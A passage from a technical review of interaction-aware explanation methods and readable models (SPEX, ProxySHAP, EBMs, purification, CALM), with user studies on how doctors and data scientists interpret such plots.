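3. **Decoding.** To find the set that a large coefficient belongs to, the method repeats each family with a chosen selection of parts switched between visible and masked. The coefficient changes sign if its set shares an odd number of parts with the selection. Switching "never" alone, for example, reverses the sign for the pair "never" and "fails", but switching both words doesn't. The pattern of signs over many selections identifies the set.
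4. **Subtraction.** The method estimates the coefficient and subtracts it from every sum that contains it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so decoding starts again and continues until it finds nothing new.

The selections in step 3 come from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications. Small coefficients act as noise and corrupt some of the signs, but the code can usually still recover the set if the set is small. Kang and colleagues chose a code suited to sets of up to about five parts.

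The number of model calls SPEX needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. With 256 masks per family, it needs 31,488 calls for inputs of 93 to 215 parts and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 parts. For inputs of 8 to 11 parts, it uses 16,128 calls, which is more than trying every possible mask would take, since there are at most 2,048.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered coefficients predict a model's output under 10,000 new random masks. They used a small classifier for film reviews and a language model with three billion parameters for two question-answering tasks. HotpotQA requires combining sentences from several articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting. The table gives the R² of these predictions. The additive column uses Banzhaf values, and the pairwise column uses Faith-Banzhaf, which required too much computation for long inputs.

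| Input | Additive | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film review, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film review, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |

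Interactions matter most in the short HotpotQA inputs, where the additive explanation leaves 62% of the variance unexplained. For long inputs, SPEX still explains more of the variance than an additive explanation, but it leaves between 29% and 52% unexplained in the rows above.

These scores measure how well an explanation fits the model's behaviour on heavily masked text. A random mask hides about half of the words, so nearly all masks of a 1,000-word review hide between 450 and 550 of them. A high R² therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation accurately describes the effect of small changes to the original review. A separate test makes smaller changes, removing only the few parts that each method ranks as most influential. On long inputs, removing the parts chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by additive methods.

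Kang and colleagues also examined wrong answers to an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini got this question wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction between the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For the small Llama model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which is about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This supports the explanation, but the sentence accounts for only a small part of the problem, since the model still got most answers wrong without it.

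### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

Tens of thousands of calls for one explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold at equal fidelity. The method masks the input at random, fits boosted trees that predict the output from the mask, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. A 300-word input takes about 4,900 to 19,700 calls at the budgets tested.

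Trees suit the task because large coefficients tend to be nested. In 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, when a set of parts had a large coefficient, on average over 80% of its subsets with one part fewer did too. Tan and colleagues proved that greedy trees learn this kind of function easily. But part of the nesting comes from the choice of transform. If an effect requires four words to appear together, the transform spreads it over all 16 subsets of those words, with coefficients of equal size. In simulations, Butler and colleagues' method did poorly when the interactions weren't nested.

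On four datasets, the explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than additive ones. Butler and colleagues also applied the method to the attention heads of an eight-billion-parameter language model, treating each head as a feature and the model's accuracy on history questions as the output. They used the results to choose which heads to switch off, and the resulting model was more accurate than one pruned with an additive method or the best of 5,000 random selections. Heads within the same layer interacted more strongly in deeper layers.

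ProxySPEX explains its trees, which may differ from the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which calculates the interactions in the trees exactly. To correct for the difference between the trees and the model, an optional step estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them to the result. On 54 datasets covering tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had a lower error than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by orders of magnitude.

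The correction sometimes makes the result worse, because its own sampling error grows quickly with the order of the interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model calls is much larger than n^(k−1) for n features and interactions of order k. With 1,000 features, this means many more than 1,000 calls for pairs and many more than a million for triples. Without the correction, the method still handles over 1,000 features. Many of the benchmark's tables came with boosted-tree models, which favours a method that fits trees, but the advantage also held for neural networks.

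### Interactions in the weights of a network

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2018) presents an earlier approach that needs no masking. It looks for features that feed into the same hidden unit, because that is where a network creates interactions. For each pair of features, the method takes the smaller of their two absolute weights in each unit, multiplies it by the unit's influence on the output, and adds up the results. Sarpong and Commey note that this makes interactions explicit without relying only on changes to individual inputs.

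The calculation takes little compute, but it can't detect when interactions cancel between units. For example, subtracting the squaring unit (x1 − x2)² from (x1 + x2)² leaves a pure interaction, but adding the two gives 2·x1² + 2·x2², which has none. The score is the same in both cases because it ignores the signs of the weights. A pair with a high score is worth checking, and a second difference on the model's predictions can settle whether the two features interact. The score also describes the whole network, so it can't show how an interaction affects a particular case.

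### Splitting the data where an effect changes

Another way to show an interaction is to draw several curves for one feature, each for a different part of the data. In the bike-rental data, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. Rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes on working days, and around midday on days off. A single curve would average these two patterns.

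*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes how methods such as REPID and GADGET find these regions. For each case, they draw a curve of a feature's effect by changing that feature while holding the others fixed, then shift the curve to average zero. If the feature has no interactions, the curves coincide. If they differ, a decision tree splits the data on the other features so that the curves within each region are as similar as possible. REPID grows a separate tree for each feature. GADGET uses one tree for several features, so it can split a feature's plot on a variable that the feature doesn't interact with.

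In the running example, the curves for x1 are straight lines with slope 1 + x2. A split at x2 = −1 separates the rising lines from the falling ones. The average slope is −0.53 below the split and 1.29 above it.

A tree that minimises the variance of the curves would split first at x2 = 0 instead. This removes 64% of the variance, compared with 44% for the split at −1, but the average slopes are then 0.20 and 1.80. Both plots rise, even though the prediction falls as x1 increases for about a third of the cases in the lower region. A second split of that region, near x2 = −0.98, reveals the reversal, with average slopes of −0.51 and 0.55. Checking the individual curves is therefore a safer way to find out whether an effect changes direction than relying on the first split.

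Even within a region, the plot shows an average. At (2, −2), the slope for x1 is −1, while the region's average slope is about half as steep. More splits reduce this error but produce more plots to read, with fewer cases in each.

### Disagreement between indices

Two interaction indices can give opposite descriptions of the same prediction. Suppose an alarm sounds when at least two of three conditions hold. In the case being explained, all three hold, and removing a condition means switching it off. The second difference for any two conditions is +1 when the third is off, because both are needed to sound the alarm, and −1 when the third is on, because either one is enough.

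Shapley-Taylor gives each pair of conditions 1/3 and each single condition 0, so the alarm appears to be all interaction. Faith-Shap gives each single condition 1/3 and each pair 0, so the alarm appears to be additive. The values add up to 1 under both methods. The Shapley interaction index is also 0 for each pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a reason to prefer their own index, Shapley-Taylor.

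Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their own index, Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives a pair −0.091, close to the loss. The Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1 because it puts more weight on small groups, where a second person makes the task possible. The sign of an interaction can therefore depend on whether an index puts more weight on small groups or large ones.

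Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, compared how useful indices are in practice. They explained a tabular foundation model on 79 small datasets, added the interactions each index selected to a GAM, and ranked nine selection methods by the GAM's accuracy. In regression, Faith-Banzhaf had the best average rank, 3.52, just ahead of Shapley-Taylor at 3.64 and Faith-Shap at 3.65. In classification, Shapley-Taylor was slightly ahead of Faith-Banzhaf. These differences are too small to show that one index is best for finding useful interactions, let alone for explaining a single prediction.

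### Long lists and missing features

A faithful list of interactions can be too long to read. SPEX kept an average of 370 coefficients for film reviews of 8 to 15 words, and ProxySPEX needed about 200 for full fidelity. Both papers acknowledge that people find interactions slow or hard to interpret. The length also depends on the choice of index. An effect that requires four words together takes 16 coefficients in the transform, but only one entry in a list that records what each exact combination adds.

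Every method that removes features must replace them with something. Kang and colleagues replaced words with an "unknown" marker and blurred parts of images. Butler and colleagues set the output of attention heads to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues used zeros for words and training averages for house data.

The values used to replace missing features can change even the sign of a reported interaction. For the product x1·x2, replacing missing features with fixed values a and b gives a second difference of (x1 − a)(x2 − b). At (2, −2), this is −4 if a and b are both 0, but +1 if a is 1 and b is −3.

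Averaging over the data avoids choosing a reference case, but SHAP's two ways of averaging give different results when features are correlated. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5, the interaction at (2, −2) in the running example is −3.5 when averaging over the whole dataset and −7.0 when averaging only over cases that share the known feature's value. Readers therefore can't interpret an interaction value without knowing how the method filled in the missing features.

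## Readable models with a limited number of interactions

Instead of explaining a black box after training, an analyst can fit a model that contains only as many interactions as people can look at. The pairwise GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = s0 + Σ sj(xj) + Σ sjk(xj, xk)

The first sum covers every feature, and the second covers a chosen list of pairs. Each pair term is a surface, which the analyst can draw as a heat map whose colours show how much each combination of values adds. Two curves and one surface reproduce the running example exactly. With real data, the analyst must first find the pairs that matter, and 46 features already form 1,035 pairs.

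### How an explainable boosting machine is fitted

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed a way to choose and fit the pairs. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released in *InterpretML*, is a fast implementation of it. The fitting has three stages:

1. **Curves.** The algorithm fits a small tree to the current errors, using one feature only, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then moves to the next feature and goes round all of them up to thousands of times. Because every step is tiny, the order of the features hardly matters, and correlated features share an effect instead of the first one taking all of it.
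2. **Ranking.** A method called FAST scores every pair by how well a very simple interaction predicts the errors that the curves leave.
3. **Surfaces.** The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked pairs and boosts a surface for each, leaving the curves fixed.

All the trees for one feature add up to a single curve, which the program stores as a lookup table. According to the documentation of InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, training has not rotated strictly through the features by default since February 2024. This can improve accuracy but may change the curves.

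To score a pair of features, FAST cuts each feature once, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average error in each. It tries all positions of the two cuts and keeps the best. Running totals of the errors let it evaluate each position without going back to the data.

In the running example, perfectly fitted curves leave an error of x1·x2 plus noise. The best cuts are at zero, which gives quadrant averages of 0.64 where the features have the same sign and −0.64 where their signs differ. Predicting these averages removes 41% of the interaction's variance, whereas no cut on a single feature removes any. An ordinary greedy tree would therefore choose its first split at random, so in the third stage Lou and colleagues search for several cuts together.

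On a ten-feature test function with 10,000 cases, FAST ranked all the pairs in under a second and put ten of the eleven true interactions at the top. The slowest of the accurate alternatives took almost a week. FAST is less reliable when there are many pairs and few cases; with 100 features, it needed about a million cases to rank the pairs reasonably well. It can also pick a false pair when one feature in the pair is correlated with a feature that does interact, although in one such test the false pair's surface shrank as boosting continued.

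Lou and colleagues then compared models on ten real datasets. On average, the pairwise GAM's error was 0.84 times the GAM's in regression and 0.81 times in classification, compared with 0.83 and 0.79 for random forests. Adding pairs therefore closed nearly the whole gap between the GAM and random forests. But the pairwise models could contain up to 1,000 surfaces, far more than anyone would read. On one telecommunications dataset with fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, 1,000 randomly chosen pairs cut the GAM's error from 21.6 to 11.4, and the pairs that FAST chose cut it to 10.6. The results show that pairwise interactions can be enough for accuracy, but they don't show that a small number of them would be enough.

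Later programs use fewer. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) gives ten pairs as the default.

### What the pneumonia model revealed

In the 1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system of readable rules had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Hospitals that relied on such predictions could have sent them home. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else they had learned, so the researchers decided against using them on patients.

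In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a pairwise GAM. They used cross-validation to select ten pairs of features, so the model had 56 terms.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| Pairwise GAM | 0.858 |

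The asthma pattern was immediately visible in the model's term for asthma. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also receive earlier and more aggressive care.

Other plots exposed problems with the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset contained no values in that range. It listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of the patients, apparently because every normal rate had been entered as zero.

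One of the surfaces showed an interaction between age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest and declined with age, perhaps because childhood and adult cancers differ. A GAM would have to add the same amount for cancer at every age.

But the model was useful to check mostly because of its one-feature terms. A plain GAM would also have revealed the patterns for asthma, lung disease and chest pain, and it was only 0.003 less accurate.

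An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it. Each term averages zero over the training data, so removing one doesn't shift the average score. If asthma also appeared in a surface, the expert would have to edit that too. Deleting the feature and retraining is less safe, because other terms can absorb its effect. Wheezing, for example, might then appear to lower the risk. For the same reason, Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causes.

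Their second model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. With 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, it had an AUC of 0.783, almost the same as boosted trees. Nobody can inspect that many plots, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by their contribution for each patient. For one patient, the top six terms were for drugs mostly used to treat cancer or the side effects of cancer treatment. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds of readmission, multiplying the odds by 4.7. Such a list makes a single prediction easier to check, but it doesn't help find a pattern like the asthma one before it affects a patient.

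### Purifying the surfaces

A surface can also contain main effects, which a reader who looks only at the curves will miss. For example, a model might consist of the surface x1·x2 and a flat curve for each feature. If each feature is independently 0 or 2 with equal probability, both have mean 1. The average prediction then rises from 0 to 2 when x1 does, even though the curve for x1 is flat. The same is true of x2.

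Lengerich and colleagues, whose algorithm InterpretML includes, call the repair purification. It moves averages out of the surface without changing any prediction:

| x1, x2 | Original surface | After moving the averages for each x1 | After moving the averages for each x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The surface averages 0 when x1 is 0 and 2 when x1 is 2, so the algorithm moves these averages into the curve for x1. The remaining surface averages −1 when x2 is 0 and 1 when x2 is 2, and the algorithm moves these into the curve for x2. The curve for x1 now averages 1, which the algorithm moves into the constant. The surface now contains only the pure interaction, (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1), which has a third of the surface's original variance. If the features are correlated, removing the averages for x2 changes those for x1,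 so the algorithm has to repeat the first two steps until all the averages are zero.

Unpurified surfaces can be misleading. In Lengerich and colleagues' model of California house prices, the surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. The model consisted of boosted trees of depth 2, which don't fit main effects first. Pairwise GAMs fitted in stages need less correction, but in a model of deaths in intensive care, purification still considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

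Purified curves are sometimes more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change the predictions, so the extra noise must already have been in the interaction surfaces.

The purified plots also depend on the population. If a model multiplies two independent features, x1 and x2, the slope of x1's curve equals the average of x2. The same model therefore gives a slope of 1 in a hospital where x2 averages 1 and a slope of 3 in a hospital where it averages 3. Lengerich and colleagues found that the population also changed the strength of the main effects in a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The orthogonal additive kernel builds the zero averages into the model, which avoids a separate purification step, but it also needs a distribution for the features.

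### Choosing interactions with a foundation model

FAST looks for interactions in the errors of a GAM, which are noisy when data are scarce. In April 2026, Jia and colleagues proposed TabDistill, which looks for them in a better model:

1. Fit TabPFN, the tabular foundation model, to the dataset.
2. Use SPEX to list the important interactions in the prediction for each case, up to three features each.
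3. Count how often each interaction appears across the cases.
4. Give the most frequent ones to an EBM, which fits its curves and interaction terms to the original data.

The foundation model is no longer needed after the third step, so the final predictions come from a model that people can plot. Jia and colleagues ranked nine selection methods, seven of which were versions of TabDistill. They used 79 datasets (35 for regression and 44 for classification), each with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features, and gave the EBM between one and eight interactions. The table gives average ranks by mean absolute error in regression, where lower is better. RuleFit takes its interactions from the rules in a tree ensemble.

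| Interactions allowed | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.21 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |

TabDistill's advantage was largest when the model could have only one interaction, which is when the model is easiest to read. When more interactions are allowed, the methods probably choose some of the same ones. In classification, TabDistill was ahead on most measures, but FAST had a slightly better average rank by AUC when the model had five or six interactions.

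Jia and colleagues also ranked six models on the regression datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. TabPFN had the best average rank at 1.63, followed by the EBM with four TabDistill interactions at 2.26 and XGBoost at 3.30. So a readable model can do better than boosted trees on small datasets, as expected when estimation error matters more than missing interactions. The ranks don't show how large the differences in error were. The comparison also left out an EBM with pairs chosen by FAST, so it can't show how much of the result is due to TabDistill. How a program fits the terms clearly matters, because pyGAM, another GAM program, used the same interactions and ranked below linear regression at 4.65.

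The chosen interactions can involve more than two features. For the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s, one involved latitude, longitude and the type of model, because the geographic pattern of prices differed between sport and other versions. Plotting it takes a separate map for each type. The choices also vary with the sample. When Jia and colleagues selected eight interactions from 400 cases instead of 500, 75% of TabDistill's choices stayed the same, compared with 60% of FAST's. They warn that TabDistill can pass on spurious interactions from the foundation model.

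### Surfaces simple enough to check

Limiting the number of surfaces helps little if people can't understand them. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces of EBMs and similar models have irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations, so experts can't compare them with what they know. He proposes the bivariate additive model, in which every term is a single smooth hill or valley over two features.

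Eight numbers describe each shape: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and four widths. It needs four widths because it can fall off at different rates on opposite sides. Each of a term's two inputs starts as a weighted mixture of all the features, and during training the weights gradually concentrate on one feature. If both inputs settle on the same feature, the term becomes a curve. The result depends on the starting values, so Koike trains the model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error.

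With three terms, the model plausibly described who survived the Titanic. One hill raised the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, another raised it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse, and a valley lowered it for adults in third class.

Koike compared a 15-term model with EBMs on six datasets. The first three rows of the table give root-mean-squared errors, where lower is better, and the other rows give AUC.

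| Dataset | Linear or logistic | EBM without pairs | 15 simple surfaces | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bike sharing | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult (income) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

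The simple surfaces did best where interactions matter most. On the bike data, they closed two thirds of the gap between the EBM without pairs and the EBM with pairs. Koike describes their accuracy as comparable to that of standard GAMs, which is somewhat generous, since the EBM without pairs did better on four of the six datasets. On the diabetes data, the simple surfaces did no better than logistic regression.

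However, the EBM with pairs was allowed many more plots. It could use up to five pairs per feature, so with the 13 features of the bike data it could have up to 65 surfaces as well as 13 curves. Koike didn't test an EBM limited to 15 terms, so we can't tell whether simple shapes reduce accuracy when the number of plots is the same.

Terms with simple shapes still need purification. A hill over sex and class contains part of the main effect of each. Two of the three Titanic terms involve sex, so a reader has to combine them to find the model's overall effect of being a woman. Koike leaves the question of whether different sets of hills can describe the same model to future work.

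### Switching curves by region

Another way to avoid surfaces is to give a feature several curves and state when each one applies. REPID and GADGET do this to explain an existing model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, from February 2026, makes such curves the model itself, called a conditionally additive local model (CALM):

g(E[y]) = s0 + Σ sj,r(xj)

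Here r is the region that the case falls into. Each feature has its own regions, defined by simple conditions on other features, such as "working day" or "hour at least 7". The training procedure first fits a black box, by default XGBoost. For each strongly interacting feature, it then grows a small tree to find regions where the feature's effect is nearly the same for all cases. It discards trees that add little to the others, then fits the curves to the original data. By default, the trees have a depth of 2, so a feature has at most four curves, and the model can represent interactions of up to three features.

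In the bike-rental model, the 8 a.m. hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A reader can find either number on one plot. A pairwise GAM of the same data splits the effect of the hour across one curve and seven surfaces.

The curves only approximate an interaction that changes gradually. In the running example, splitting at x2 = 0 captures 64% of the interaction's variance, and four curves for x1 capture 88%. With noise of variance 1, the best R² is 0.50 for an additive model, 0.66 with the split, 0.72 with four curves, and 0.75 with a single surface.

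Results on 24 real datasets are consistent with this. A difference counted as a draw if it was no larger than the variation between test folds.

| CALM compared with | Better | Draw | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM without pairs | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| EBM with pairs | 1 | 12 | 11 |

CALM is thus a safe improvement on a GAM. The paper describes CALM's accuracy as broadly comparable to that of pairwise GAMs, which fits the classification results (seven draws and three losses) better than the regression results, where CALM lost on eight of 14 datasets. On the datasets where XGBoost beat the GAM, CALM typically closed 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. Allowing trees of depth 3 raised these figures to 49% and 41%, but in regression it roughly doubled the number of interactions to read.

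A feature's plot can leave out part of that feature's effect. If temperature has different curves before and after 7 a.m., moving the hour past 7 also switches the temperature curve, so the prediction jumps by an amount that the hour's own curve doesn't show. CALM marks such places with a dotted line. In the bike model, the hidden jump between 6 and 7 a.m. adds 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the other features.

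A feature's contribution is a single number, but it can also be ambiguous. When two features interact, a tree could select either feature's curve by the value of the other, and the procedure usually keeps only one of these two trees. If it keeps the tree for the hour, the whole interaction with working days counts as part of the hour's effect. In refits on five overlapping parts of the data, 71% of the features had the same tree structure every time.

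### What each model asks of a reader

The table below compares the four kinds of model for ten features. It assumes ten pairs for the EBM, Koike's 15 terms, and eight extra curves for CALM, about its average across the 24 datasets. The EBM averaged 14 to 15 surfaces on those datasets.

| Model | Plots in the whole model | To compute one prediction | To see the effect of one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
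| GAM | 10 curves | read 10 heights | 1 curve |
| EBM with pairs | 10 curves and 10 surfaces | read 20 values | 1 curve and, on average, 2 surfaces |
| Simple surfaces | 15 surfaces | read 15 values | on average, 3 surfaces |
| CALM | 18 curves in 10 plots | check up to 2 conditions per feature, then read 10 heights | 1 plot, plus any hidden jumps |

CALM needs the fewest plots for questions about one feature, and the simple surfaces need fewer readings per prediction than the EBM. These counts treat all plots as equally hard to read, which favours the EBM if its surfaces are as irregular as Koike describes. They also assume the effects are spread evenly over the features, but in the bike data seven of the EBM's surfaces involved the hour, which made the feature a reader most needs to understand the hardest to read.

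## What people understand from these explanations

The number of plots in a model measures how much there is to read, but not how well people read it. Lou and colleagues called pairwise GAMs intelligible in 2013. In 2020, a team at a German university hospital pointed out that nobody had tested this claim on people, and tested it with the hospital's own doctors.

### Doctors reading curves and surfaces

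In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a pairwise GAM to predict deaths in hospital using data from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care. The model had 34 curves and 34 surfaces. Twelve doctors watched a ten-minute video about such models and then answered questions about four of the curves and four of the surfaces.

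The doctors answered 91% of the questions correctly when they only had to read single values off the plots. Each doctor also judged 30 statements, such as that a respiratory rate of about 20 breaths per minute carried the lowest risk, and they got 83% right. Guessing would give 50%, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer about two thirds of the time. Their median rating of their own understanding was still "certain".

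The doctors did about as well on surfaces as on curves. This is encouraging for pairwise GAMs, but the test was easier than checking a whole model. Many of the 34 surfaces showed only a faint pattern, and the researchers chose ones with relevant medical content for the test. Each question also concerned a single plot, so the doctors never had to combine a feature's curve with its surfaces.

Hegselmann and colleagues had deliberately included four plots that contradicted medical knowledge, and they asked the doctors which of the eight to keep in the model. The doctors' agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some kept most of the plots and said they would treat the output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they knew. One of the main advantages of a GAM is that people can edit it, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model,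 but two hospitals that edited the same GAM could end up with very different models.

The doctors complained most often about faint surfaces and about risks that jumped up and down with small changes in a feature. These complaints give some support to Koike's criticism of irregular surfaces. Correlated features also caused trouble. The model had separate curves for the total score on a coma scale and for each of the scores that make up this total, so none of these curves made sense alone.

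### Visible models and missed errors

People can read a model correctly and still use it badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, in four experiments. Participants saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions. The groups differed in whether the model used two features or eight and whether they could see its coefficients. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, a fifth group had no model.

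For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw a model with two coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw eight coefficients were worst, even compared with people who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison between eight coefficients and none, but the second experiment gave the same result. A model with ten curves and ten surfaces gives people much more to take in than eight coefficients.

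Seeing a simple model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants deviated from the visible two-feature model about as much as from the hidden eight-feature model, although on average they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its predictions.

Both models left out the interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms, adding $350,000 for each bathroom however many bedrooms the apartment had. They therefore predicted far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, participants who could see the coefficients, including the one that caused the error, gave estimates closer to the inflated prediction than participants who couldn't see them. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without any model made better estimates than people with one.

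The later experiments suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. When participants had to estimate every price before seeing the model, those who could see the coefficients corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference in error correction between participants with visible and hidden coefficients almost disappeared.

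These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, where plots exposed several of the model's errors. The researchers there were examining the model, while the participants here were making one estimate after another and had no medical or property expertise. Seeing a model's effects may therefore help someone who audits it but not someone who uses it case by case.

### Data scientists misreading GAM and SHAP displays

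Experts don't necessarily use the plots to look for errors either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in an income dataset and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore it, six with a GAM and five with SHAP values for a LightGBM model. For one fault, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong. One participant wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems.

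In a larger survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, GAM users answered questions about the displays more accurately than SHAP users, were more confident, and found the task less demanding. But the two programs also draw their charts differently, so the result doesn't show that SHAP's treatment of interactions caused the difference.

Very few participants understood what either program's scores meant. Each score is a contribution to a sum, and someone who doesn't know that can't tell what the sum leaves out. When asked what the score axis meant in the explanation of a single prediction, only 5.6% described it accurately. About 55% didn't understand it at all, and many of those who got it wrong thought it showed the prediction itself. For the one-feature plots, 1.9% gave an accurate description.

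Kaur and colleagues shuffled the feature names for about half of the participants, so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing as the others to put it into use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for use. People with more experience read the displays more accurately and gave lower ratings.

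### Black boxes and readable models in public policy

If people often misread the displays, a readable model may have little practical advantage over a black box. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group used models that predicted which students would fail, and the real estate group used models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

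Each participant worked with one black box, a random forest shown with or without SHAP values, and one readable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree. Every participant also saw a list of each feature's overall importance. For each model, they had to predict its output for one student or house and then name its most important feature.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and readable models on either task. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing. Many chose the feature at the top of the decision tree as the most important, whether or not it was. Although they could see the whole tree, its layout encouraged a wrong conclusion about how the features worked together.

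The study is good evidence that publishing a formula or a tree doesn't guarantee understanding, but weaker evidence that black boxes are as understandable as readable models. With 160 answers per group on each task, the study could easily have missed a difference of up to about ten percentage points. Participants may also have anticipated an output from general knowledge, such as that large houses cost more. The question about the most important feature confused some of them, because it came with a particular student or house but was about the whole model. Neither task required participants to predict what would happen if a feature changed, and additive explanations of a model with interactions are least reliable for such predictions.

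The accuracy results depended just as much on the measure. For houses, the best black box classified 89% of cases correctly and the best readable model 88%. But for an inspector who could visit only a quarter of the houses, what matters is the share of the top-ranked quarter that were expensive. On that measure, XGBoost scored 85% and the best readable model 78%. The random forest that participants used also scored 78%, so the survey didn't test whether people could understand XGBoost, the model with the clear advantage.

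### Two ways of showing an interaction

None of these studies gave one group an additive explanation and another group an explanation of the same model that included its interactions. Such experiments remain very rare, even though they would test directly whether reporting interactions helps people. A 2026 study comes closer, but it compares two ways of showing interactions.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* asked 25 people how the hour affects bike rentals. They answered once using CALM's separate curves for different conditions and once using the curve and surfaces of a pairwise GAM. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

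| Question or group | CALM | Pairwise GAM |
|---|---|---|
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals? | 40 | 12 |
| Another question about a change in the hour | 68 | 56 |
| Both questions, all participants | 54 | 34 |
| Both questions, 13 advanced or expert participants | 65 | 31 |

Expertise didn't help with the surfaces. Together with the doctors' results, this suggests that people can read one surface but struggle to combine several plots. However, the studies are only loosely comparable because their questions and participants differed.

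The result for CALM is promising but is based on only two questions. All participants also used CALM first, after learning to read its curves through five warm-up questions, and had no similar practice with surfaces. A fair test would train participants equally on both displays and vary the order.

### Learning additive and interacting rules

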